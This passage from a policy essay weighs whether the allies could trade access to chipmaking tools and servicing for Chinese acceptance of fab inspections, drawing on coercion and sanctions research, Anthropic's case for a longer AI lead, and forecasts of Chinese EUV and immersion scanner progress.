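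All of this concerns chips, and tools differ in at least one important way. A smuggled chip works once someone plugs it in, whereas a lithography scanner needs its maker's engineers to assemble it and keep it running. The point about algorithms applies better to tools. If Chinese developers can do more with fewer chips, a machine for making chips is worth somewhat less to them. But they could also use better algorithms to get more out of every extra chip, and Chatham House accepts that the controls do limit the computing power of Chinese companies. Its case means that the allies can expect China to concede less in return for access to the tools, but it doesn't show that access is worthless.

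### Why China would doubt the promise

If the allies make a conditional offer, China still has to believe that they will keep their side of it, and the allies' strength makes that harder to believe.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so. A powerful state can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily make a new demand after the target has complied. They take the idea from Schelling, who pointed out that it is hard to prove in advance that someone who gives up one mile will not face a demand for a second. They think the best proof is a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of leaving compliant countries alone.

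They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 with China as the coercer. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the islands that Japan administers as the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyu, and threatened provocations against American forces if Washington refused. Cebul and colleagues randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or made further demands afterwards.

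Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the promise by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about a third of a point, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

In the experiment, Chinese superiority still made respondents less willing to resist overall, because it strengthened their belief in the threat more than it weakened their belief in the promise. But the typical respondent initially thought the threat about as likely as not to be carried out, so that belief had room to grow. Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power may backfire when the target already believes the threat, which is probably closer to China's position. After seven years without EUV scanners, Beijing can hardly doubt that the allies are willing to withhold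 tools, so further tightening would do little to strengthen its belief in the threat and might still weaken its belief in the promise.

The respondents were ordinary Americans imagining themselves as policy advisers in a scenario about islands. The result is evidence that people reason this way, but weaker evidence about what China's leaders would do.

### Three ways to lose control of a promise

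Pauly calls the same tension the assurance dilemma. The steps a government takes to make its threat convincing tend to make its promise of relief less convincing. Some targets suspect that the coercer was never sincere, but even a sincere government can end up punishing a country that complied. Pauly describes three ways this happens, all of which could affect a bargain over chipmaking tools.

If a coercer attaches several demands to the same punishment, a target that meets only one of them gets no relief, because the others are still outstanding. American chip controls look much like this from China. Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI and robotics institute in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that Amodei's proposals combined AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests in a single framework. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the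 newspaper that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. If Xiao is right, admitting inspectors would not remove that motive.

Pauly's remedy is to separate the demands and give each its own penalty. The allies could list the controls they would lift in exchange for inspections and say that others, such as those on military buyers, would stay. China would get less than it wanted, but it would know in advance what it would gain by accepting inspections.

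Someone else, such as Congress or the next president in the United States, may also be able to punish the target whatever the negotiators agree. According to Chatham House, the second Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's main rule on chip exports in May 2025 and relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress pushed to tighten them. A separate bill, the MATCH Act, would direct the Commerce Department to restrict exports of chipmaking tools on its own if allied governments did not follow. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that a promise from one part of the US government would bind the others.

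Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration dealt with a similar worry by negotiating a law that limited how Congress could block the deal. The next president withdrew from the deal anyway. A law might protect a chip bargain from Congress, but it would do little to stop a president determined to abandon the bargain.

The remaining danger is that the concession reveals something that provokes the coercer. If an audit exposed how a Chinese fab had got around export controls, some of the governments that had just promised relief would want new penalties. Pauly advises coercers to show the target how much they already know, so that it can confess without revealing anything new. The toolmakers' sales and service records would help with this. The allies could start with the machines on those records and offer an amnesty for any others that inspectors found, although it would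 be hard to win support in Washington for an amnesty for smuggling.

Pauly's account of the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 shows how badly such a failure can end. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, which gave it at least as strong a hold as the allies have on advanced lithography. As Pauly tells it, Japan offered concessions in late August and early September, and President Roosevelt responded by adding conditions. In November the United States added ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that no concession would end the embargo and went to war. Historians explain that war in several ways, and a militaristic government bent on empire might have chosen it anyway. But Japan did not think the Americans were bluffing, so that cannot be why the embargo failed.

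### What staged relief can fix

The usual answer is to exchange small steps. China might admit inspectors to one fab, and the allies might guarantee a year of parts and servicing for it. If either side cheated, the other would have lost little and could stop.

This works best against the fear that relief will never arrive. Pauly distinguishes this from the fear that the coercer will reimpose the punishment years later, and finds that targets care more about the immediate danger. If the pressure is painful enough, they sometimes accept a real risk of later betrayal. A promise therefore has to be credible enough for the target to take that risk, but it can fall well short of certain.

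China could also retaliate. Pauly expects threats between equals to be more reassuring than threats against the weak, because each side can punish the other for breaking its word. China could expel the inspectors or cut off rare earths, while Libya and Iraq had no comparable leverage. In this respect, studies of American pressure on small countries probably overstate China's problem.

Kydd and McManus see less need for assurances. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, they use a formal model to argue that threats are widely useful and that assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. If China refused inspectors, the allies would presumably respond with more export controls, not war, so they might need to offer less assurance than the nuclear cases suggest. They would still need to offer some, since China has no reason to accept inspections in exchange for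 relief it does not expect to receive.

Staged relief does little to protect China in the longer term. The allies can stop servicing a machine at any time, and China cannot then take back what inspectors have learned. After several rounds, the allies would know a great deal about Chinese fabs and would still be able to reimpose the controls. China could limit this by leaving its most sensitive sites until last, but those are also the sites the allies would most want to see.

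### What Chinese officials say about the controls

Chinese officials describe the controls as recurring pressure. In November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department issued a rule to stop restricted countries and companies from using advanced chips remotely. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to the two countries' common understandings. People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), which quotes this statement, also accuses the United States of using its own laws to dictate policy to the Netherlands and Japan.

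The most relevant complaint is the one about common understandings, which implies that the United States reached an understanding with China and then added a new restriction. A spokesperson would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, and an American official would probably answer that the understandings never covered remote access. But if China's leaders believe even part of the complaint, they will value an American promise less.

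These are objections to export controls, and they do not show how China would respond to a proposal for inspectors. The closest thing to evidence is a set of regulations that China's State Council issued on 7 April 2026. They allow China to take countermeasures when another country applies its laws abroad in ways that China considers unlawful and harmful to its sovereignty, security or development.

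The legal form of an inspection could therefore matter a good deal, even if the inspectors did exactly the same work. If American officials entered a Chinese fab because an American export licence required it, Beijing could easily call this long-arm jurisdiction. Beijing would find it much harder to make that complaint about inspectors from an international body, who would be there under a treaty that China had signed.

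### Conceding to a rival

Even a promise that China fully believed would not guarantee its consent, because the concession itself could hurt China later. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) builds a theory of sanctions on this point. In this theory, countries that expect to quarrel again consider how a concession will affect the next dispute as well as their immediate losses in this one. A concession affects the next dispute both through what they hand over and through the reputation they get for backing down.

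Governments are most eager to sanction their adversaries, who are the least likely to give in. Drezner opens with the cases of Iraq and Israel. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, and it still refused to leave Kuwait. Israel faced much milder pressure when the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees over new settlements in the occupied territories, yet a new Israeli government agreed to a freeze in 1992. Israel expected to remain an American ally, so it had less reason to worry about how the United States would exploit the concession.

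Drezner's predictions also depend on how much more a deadlock hurts the target than the country imposing the sanctions. He expects adversaries to make moderate concessions if that gap is large and minor ones if it is small. He expects allies to make significant concessions if the gap is large and to face no sanctions if it is small. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) reports statistical tests that strongly support the theory.

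China and the United States expect more conflict, so the theory predicts a moderate concession at best. Withholding EUV scanners may meet the condition for one, since it hurts China badly and costs the allies only sales they have learned to do without. Cutting off immersion tools and servicing would meet it less well, because China is one of ASML's largest customers and the loss would hurt both sides. Drezner does not say what a moderate concession on chip fabs would look like. Advance notice of new fabs or visits to a few older ones might qualify, but cameras and resident inspectors in every advanced fab seem to go well beyond that.

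Later experience is consistent with the theory's pessimism. In *How not to sanction*, Drezner examines the sanctions on Iraq between its two wars with the United States and those the Trump administration reimposed on Iran in 2018. Both sets of sanctions did crippling damage but produced no observable concession.

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that threats against much weaker countries often fail because the target is protecting its reputation. A country that gives in once may invite further demands, so it can be rational to resist even a threat it believes. Sechser's remedy is to ask for less or to add a side payment that makes up for the lost reputation. He thinks strong countries often get this wrong, partly because their strength makes it harder to judge how much giving in would harm the target.

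Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They think a target resists when it expects more intolerable demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has. If Sechser is right, the allies could improve their offer with a few extra tools. But if Cebul and colleagues are right, extra tools would do little to reduce China's suspicion, and the allies would first need to spend several years keeping smaller promises.

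Conditional access does not remove this obstacle, because China would still be making a concession to a rival. Mutual inspections would reduce it. If Chinese inspectors worked in American fabs on the same terms, each side would learn about the other and neither would look as though it had simply given in. Neutral inspectors who reported only chip counts would reduce it further, because the allies would learn less that they could use against China. But these changes work by making inspections less damaging to China, and they would help just as much if the allies had no tools to withhold.

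### Inspectors need help every day

Tami Biddle observes in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that American officers tend to resist the idea that coercion requires the enemy's cooperation, and would rather keep the initiative. Many demands require only a single act of cooperation that the coercer can see at once, such as handing over a prisoner or withdrawing from a town.

Inspecting a chip fab requires years of cooperation from the host. It must issue visas, let inspectors in at short notice, keep the cameras running, make engineers available and provide accurate records of wafers and parts. It can do each of these things slowly or incompletely while claiming to comply with the agreement. A fab manager can say that a camera would expose a trade secret, and this will sometimes be true. Experienced staff can be on leave when the inspectors want to interview them.

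Pressure can encourage a country to admit inspectors without fully cooperating, as Iraq did in the 1990s. According to Pauly, it confessed only to what it thought the weapons inspectors already knew. Once Saddam Hussein decided that the sanctions would never end, he told his advisers that the choice was between "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." A host that expects sanctions to continue whether or not it cooperates has no reason to help.

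Chipmaking tools give the allies an unusually good way to deal with slow obstruction, at least for a while. A fab that relies on foreign scanners constantly needs parts and repairs, so the allies could provide them in small amounts as long as inspectors were getting what they needed. If a week of camera footage went missing, the allies might delay the next delivery of parts, which is far more proportionate than threatening a trade war. A fab that keeps losing its records also gives inspectors a reason to look harder.

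But small penalties work only against obstruction that the inspectors notice, and only in fabs that still need foreign parts. Territorial inspection is meant to cover the fabs that do not. Pressure might get inspectors into those fabs, but their usefulness there would depend on China having its own reason to want the agreement to work.

### How much of this counts against all leverage

Coercion has a poor but not hopeless record. Pauly cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. Pressure on nuclear weapons programmes has worked much more often, winning some concession in 15 of the 21 attempts Pauly identifies. That count is generous because it includes temporary and partial concessions, but it is hard to reconcile with a general claim that pressure cannot produce cooperation.

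The 21 attempts Pauly counts are a weaker precedent for China than they look. They were aimed at 14 countries, none of them a great power. Several, including West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea, depended on the United States for protection, and Drezner would expect countries like these to concede more readily. Pauly leaves out China's own nuclear programme because other governments considered confronting it but decided not to.

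Of these arguments, only the claim that China has nothing to gain is limited to unconditional denial, and setting a clear condition for access answers it. Doubts about the allies' promise weaken every kind of leverage, but the allies can reduce them by taking small steps, separating their demands and keeping their word. Even under the best-designed offer, China would be reluctant to concede to a rival and inspectors would need daily help, which limits how much inspection the allies can obtain in exchange for the tools. An offer of conditional access might plausibly win a modest arrangement, such as declarations and visits at fabs that still use foreign machines. Monitoring that covered every advanced fab and continued after the foreign machines were gone would require China to want it for its own reasons.

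## Two other positions: keep the monopoly, or bargain as equals

Some people oppose trading tools for inspections mainly for reasons other than doubt that coercion works. One group would withhold the tools whatever China offered, because they want the United States to stay ahead in computing power. Another group expects rivals to open their factories to inspectors only when they bargain as equals. If this second group is right, an agreement might become easier once China can make its own tools.

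### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for keeping the lead. It describes two possible versions of the year 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has left gaps in the controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The case starts from computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The American lead in finished models is much smaller, and Anthropic described it in May 2026 as "at least several months". Anthropic attributes the difference to Chinese companies getting around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and training their own models on the output of American ones (distillation).

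Anthropic wants governments to close these routes, along with the gaps that still let Chinese fabs buy and maintain some immersion scanners. It thinks those gaps help China become self-sufficient. Many people fear instead that the controls give China a reason to build its own tools. Anthropic replies, much as Perry World House does, that Beijing's effort began before the controls. It adds that the effort has made little progress in the most complex parts of the supply chain.

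Chhabra (2025) had already applied this reasoning to tools in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that tools were the "most durable leverage" in the AI race. A country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a full set of tools lets it produce chips for years and is exceptionally hard to replicate. Chhabra wanted more bans covering all of China, restrictions on all its advanced fabs and toolmakers, and an end to allied parts and servicing for those fabs.

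Chhabra named no concession that would get China the tools, although leverage usually means something that can win a concession. Chhabra thought the main question for American policy was how to keep China behind "for as long as possible".

Chhabra also warned against trading advanced US technology for Chinese export licenses for rare earths and other minerals, because the deal would last only until China could make the technology itself. The same objection would apply to inspections granted in exchange for tools, so Chhabra and the supporters of acting now disagree mostly about lock-in.

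Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, as its Chinese critics point out, but others support tighter controls for military reasons. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) urge the United States to rally its partners to keep China from getting tools critical to its military ambitions.

### What Amodei says about China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants AI development to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

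1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

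Amodei also argues for a limit on how much American companies should slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile article, quotes the essay as saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries. If American companies slowed by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and then run the risks that the Americans were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

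To protect the lead, Amodei asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is mainly about American legislation but briefly restates the plan. In this version, the United States pursues coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei welcomes the hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents, but calls a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

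On a plain reading, the two essays support talks with China but rule out bargaining over chipmaking tools. The evaluators in Amodei's first step would work inside AI companies, and Anthropic volunteered to admit them. A Chinese chipmaker would need a different reason to let inspectors into its fabs. In a CBS interview that Shultz describes, Amodei said only that the United States and China could probably agree to ban using AI to make bioterrorism weapons. Such a treaty would not obviously require counting chips.

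### How a lead might bring China to the table

Under Amodei's limit, the length of the lead determines how much AI can be delayed. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of 12 to 24 months could allow that much delay, while a lead of several months would not. Withholding tools from China is one way to lengthen the lead, so Amodei can consistently want both slower AI and tighter controls.

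A large lead might also make China more willing to negotiate. Anthropic expects engagement on safety to go best when the American advantage is large, and thinks a commanding lead would give the United States leverage on AI governance and trade. It says little about how this would work. One possibility is the bargain in Plan A, in which China's leaders prefer an enforced tie to a race they are losing.

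A lead would also reduce how much inspection an agreement needed. Suppose the United States were two years ahead and a hidden Chinese fab could make up one year before anyone found it. The United States would still be ahead when it discovered the cheating. If it were only six months ahead, the same fab could put China in front, so the United States would want much tighter inspections before agreeing to slow down. A country with a large lead can therefore accept the partial arrangement that China is most likely to grant.

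If Anthropic is right that the gap in computing power is widening, the United States might get better terms in 2028 than in 2026, which is an argument against hurrying. But the allies' lead in computing power can grow while their monopoly on tools weakens. If Nvidia's output doubled and Huawei's stayed the same, Huawei's would fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers could be close to finishing a production scanner, which would end the allies' monopoly.

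### Why tools could be an expensive way to pay

Selling China advanced scanners would ease the chip shortage that gave it a reason to bargain, and China could keep the machines if it later expelled the inspectors. The allies could instead offer only to keep servicing the scanners China already has, which looks like a much smaller concession. Chiu (2026) disputes this in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, writing that China's new immersion scanners are not ready for production but that allied and American servicing is speeding up their development. This is probably because toolmakers improve their machines by testing them in working fabs, which foreign engineers help keep running. Chhabra opposes the use of Chinese tools in American fabs partly because it would give the toolmakers valuable information.

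If Chiu is right, each year of servicing offered in exchange for inspections would also hasten the end of the monopoly. But ending the service would help Chinese toolmakers gain customers they now struggle to win, because a fab that can no longer get help with its Dutch scanners has a much stronger reason to try a Chinese one.

### The risks of staying ahead

Advocates of the lead have not settled when the United States should start using it to bargain. In Anthropic's better scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and Anthropic does not say how large it must be before the United States offers China terms. By then, American companies and the armed forces would have made plans that depended on keeping it. China would have reason to suspect that the offer would never come.

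It is also hard to use the same lead for both safety work and bargaining. If American companies were 18 months ahead and used 12 of those months to make their systems safer, they would have only six months left to bargain with, unless China slowed down too. Tighter controls might restore some of the lead, but the United States would then be asking for China's cooperation while trying to push it further behind.

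China's first reaction was discouraging. Stan reports that its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", and adds that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Some of this was probably for show, but it gives no sign that the prospect of a longer American lead makes Beijing more cooperative.

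A very large American lead could also be dangerous. According to a 2025 FP Analytics report cited in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), China's leaders could move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed that American companies were close to AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They would be trying to act before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard does not want the United States to stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not explained what the United States must lead in, or by how much.

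It is hard to tell how likely such a response is. China has gone years without EUV scanners and has not gone to war over them, and an attack on Taiwan would threaten the source of many of the chips it wants. But advocates of the lead are relying on China's leaders to negotiate if they fall behind. Goldstein and Salib think those leaders would reject any deal that made second place permanent. So until there was an agreement, the United States would have to convince them that China was losing but could still end up as an equal.

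### Waiting until China can bargain as an equal

The argument for bargaining as equals starts from the premise that rivals can agree to inspections when each cares more about what it would learn about the other than about the secrets it would reveal. The usual model is the Cold War, when the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors as a nuclear equal, though it had other reasons too.

Hardly anyone seems to have applied this idea to chip fabs, and the writers who come closest do not recommend waiting for China to catch up. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies to Amodei that dangers on the scale he describes require rules that reach beyond a group of democracies. It proposes using decades of experience in arms control to design verification that can work between rivals with little trust. A body that countries outside the coalition also accept as legitimate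 would have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. China would not need its own scanners for this, but the United States would have to treat China as a party to the rules and not only as their target.

Chinese tools could change the bargain more directly by making a fab's secrets less dangerous to share. Today, a complete list of a Chinese fab's tools would show the allies which foreign machines and parts the fab could not do without, and so which controls would hurt it most. If the machines were Chinese, the list would be much less useful for planning new controls.

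Once toolmakers' records no longer covered the important Chinese fabs, the allies would also have more to learn from inspections and might offer more to get them, including access for Chinese inspectors to American fabs. China, no longer dependent on the allies for tools, would have less reason to fear that they would take an inspection deal and then demand more.

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the case for acting now. Access to allied tools was worth 100 to China at first and 30 a few years later. Suppose the harm to China from admitting inspectors would be 150 today, and inspecting American fabs in return would be worth 20. China would refuse today, since access and reciprocal inspections together would be worth only 120. If independence reduced the harm from admitting inspectors to 40, China would accept later, since the two benefits together would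 be worth 50. The value of access would fall, as supporters of early action expect, but the harm from being inspected would fall further.

It is uncertain whether China would then find inspections so much easier to accept. It would no longer need to hide its dependence on foreign machines, but it would have new secrets in its replacement machines and the factories that make them. China might well consider its first working EUV scanner more sensitive than any list of smuggled Dutch parts.

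### The price of waiting

A bargain between equals might be easier to sign, but it might also be harder to verify, because inspections would begin after China had its own tools. Inspectors would need to find out how many chips the fabs had already made, without complete foreign records to check against. Every year of uncounted production would enlarge the possible hidden stock.

A close race could also make AI companies less careful. Anthropic argues that if Chinese and American models were nearly equal, companies would release new ones faster and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to restrain them. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Companies may test more than they publish, but that record still gives little reason to expect caution from either side.

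How a close race affects diplomacy depends partly on what governments think they are racing for. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that the first country to build something like human-level AI will win outright. A government that believed this would be unlikely to agree to stop at a tie, because a little cheating could decide the race. Bargaining as equals would be more realistic if both governments thought they could survive the other having a narrow lead.

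China may also become willing for reasons unrelated to tools. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer says that Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects its current rivalry with the United States and is not permanent. Its position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models.

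This argument is about fear, and China could become afraid while it still depended on foreign tools. Singer also warns that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. So even if China were frightened and the United States were willing, they might not have reliable verification methods ready.

### What China might do by 2031

The competing positions imply different forecasts for the next five years, though mostly without explicit dates. Supporters of an early trade should expect China to offer the most now and less each year as its tools improve. Advocates of keeping the lead should expect little from China while it can still hope to keep up by getting around the controls. If governments prevented that, these advocates would expect more serious talks from about 2028, when the lead could reach 12 to 24 months. Otherwise, they would expect China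 to catch up and help set the rules for AI on worse terms for democracies.

Someone who favours bargaining as equals should expect China to refuse inspections now, and perhaps to become more open to mutual inspections as Chinese tools enter production. But China could still be well short of independence from allied tools in 2031. Five years of refusals would then fit the theory without properly testing whether independence makes China more open to inspections.

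A serious accident at a Chinese AI company would be better evidence of Beijing's motives if it happened while China was still behind in both chips and tools. If Beijing then accepted inspectors, fear would explain the decision better than equality would. If it accepted them only after its own scanners worked, the case for bargaining as equals would look much stronger.

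## How long will the tool monopoly last?

Each of these forecasts depends on when Chinese tools become good enough. That is hard to follow from the news, because reporters describe a machine as working at four very different stages:

1. A prototype performs the basic function in a laboratory, such as producing EUV light.
2. A fab uses the tool to make saleable chips at a bearable cost.
3. Toolmakers build enough reliable machines for volume production.
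4. Chinese firms also supply the parts, materials and repairs, which makes the fabs independent.

Many years can pass between a prototype tool and commercial chips. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV followed in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

A threat to stop selling tools loses most of its force once China can produce its own in volume. Before then, a fab may have a Chinese scanner that makes good chips, but it can't buy enough of these scanners to expand. Afterwards, losing the foreign supplier means slower or more expensive machines, which a determined government can tolerate. A threat to stop supplying parts and repairs works until the fabs are independent of foreign suppliers, though it matters less as foreign machines become a smaller part of the fleet. If China's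 leaders expected volume production in two years, they would also expect a cut-off to hurt them for those two years and do little harm after that.

### EUV: a prototype and a weak light source

Reuters found that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's scanners. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. By August 2026 the prototype was producing EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

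Sceptics give much later dates. Analysts at the bank UBS, cited in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), think China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the group behind Plan A, puts the date at 2037 to 2044.

Much of this disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different stages. The dates of 2028 and 2030 are for the first chips from a prototype, while the AI Futures Project forecasts large-scale commercial production of 5-nanometre chips. The later forecast could still be right even if the machine in Shenzhen prints a chip in 2030.

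The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate in two ways when China could reach 5-nanometre production with its own EUV tools. The first uses the 23 years it took the industry to get from an EUV research consortium in 1997 to 5-nanometre production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038. Adding them to 2021, when Huawei and others stepped up their work, gives 2044. The second compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's early machines. It roughly resembles the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production, which gives 2037 to 2039.

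These dates are based on one company's experience, ASML's, and China's position is different. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as an early attempt to make the light from xenon. It has hired ASML engineers, hacked the company and bought parts from its old machines. China's national chip fund is looking to invest $48 billion in its current phase and explicitly targets lithography. But China's suppliers and fabs have far less experience than Zeiss, Trumpf and TSMC had, and controls on other advanced tools make it harder to test an EUV scanner at the finest scale.

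The effect of AI is the hardest to estimate, because ASML had nothing like it when developing EUV. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI agents could help write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. Physical work would still take time; Zeiss, for example, needs months to produce the mirrors. But the AI Futures Project's dates don't include any speed-up from AI, which is a good reason to think they may be too late.

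In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source in Shanghai. The company says the source has a 1,000-watt driving laser, produces just over 15 watts of EUV light, and has run continuously for more than 100 hours (EconoTimes, *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026). ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026), and its current ones deliver roughly 600 watts.

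Photoresist needs a certain dose of light, so a scanner with a fortieth of the power would take roughly 40 times as long for each exposure. To match ASML at the same efficiency, Langdao would need a driving laser of about 40,000 watts.

Langdao says that 90% of the components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. Even if this is right, it applies only to the light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names output power and long-term stability as major obstacles. However, a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, compared with 15 watts for Langdao's source.

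China has reasons to make its progress look faster than it is. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said the announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Chinese state funding produces a flurry of projects, many of which duplicate others or fail technically. Both warnings are sensible for Langdao's public display but apply less well to the Shenzhen prototype, which China tried hard to hide.

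### Immersion scanners: five machines on trial

China is much closer with immersion scanners. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from China's two main scanner developers. The company plans to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. It had delivered the first five by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), and fabs were starting to test them on production lines, the step between a prototype and saleable chips.

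ASML expects to ship 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). On those plans, Chinese output would grow from about 4% of ASML's to about 12%. China's own purchases are a better yardstick, because ASML supplies the whole world. The AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. Twenty Chinese scanners would equal nearly half of a year's imports if they worked as well as the imported machines.

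Aishengna's scanners almost certainly won't match ASML's at first. ASML's best immersion scanners expose 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nanometres, while Aishengna has published no figures. Alignment is especially important for China because its 7-nanometre chips depend on repeated exposures. Since September 2025, SMIC has been testing an earlier Chinese scanner, which the Financial Times compared to an ASML model from 2008. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that a handful of scanners is a long way from machines that a fab can rely on over thousands of wafer runs.

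The new scanners also depend on foreign suppliers. Many critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited output to about five machines this year, Tom's Hardware reports. Japan could therefore slow the programme even after the scanners are shown to work.

Five machines on trial are mild evidence that China is ahead of the AI Futures Project's forecast, which put commercial-scale Chinese immersion scanners in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews treated the start of production, a month after the forecast, as an embarrassment for the project. But the forecast was for 7-nanometre production on a large commercial scale, and it already accounted for reports that China aimed to mass-produce a less capable scanner in 2027.

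UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume in two to five years, so between 2028 and 2031. The AI Futures Project's range for 7-nanometre scanners is later, from 2032 to 2038. Both could be right, because a scanner that prints 28-nanometre features reliably may still be too inaccurate for the repeated exposures that 7-nanometre chips need. Chinese academics and chip executives have proposed a similar order for the national plan that runs to 2030, with a complete domestic production system for 28-nanometre chips by then but only a trial run of a fully domestic 7-nanometre line.

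Less accurate scanners could still help China make advanced chips. A fab could use them for older products, or for the less demanding layers of an advanced chip, and save its ASML machines for the hardest layers. The allies' best threat, to stop selling immersion scanners, will therefore probably lose most of its force around the early 2030s, perhaps a few years sooner. The allies would then have only the offer of EUV scanners, which is riskier but should remain attractive for longer.

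### Optics, lasers and photoresist

Reuters' sources say the Chinese EUV prototype trails ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optical systems like Zeiss's. Zeiss makes these in a subsidiary that is almost a quarter owned by ASML and works exclusively with it, so China cannot buy them openly. The team has salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components, with a camera filming each desk and a bonus for success. This is a reasonable way to learn how a part works, but the team would still have to learn to make mirrors of that quality in quantity.

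Lasers and light sources look more promising. UBS found a surge in Chinese patents for both. A team led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% a commercial source needs.

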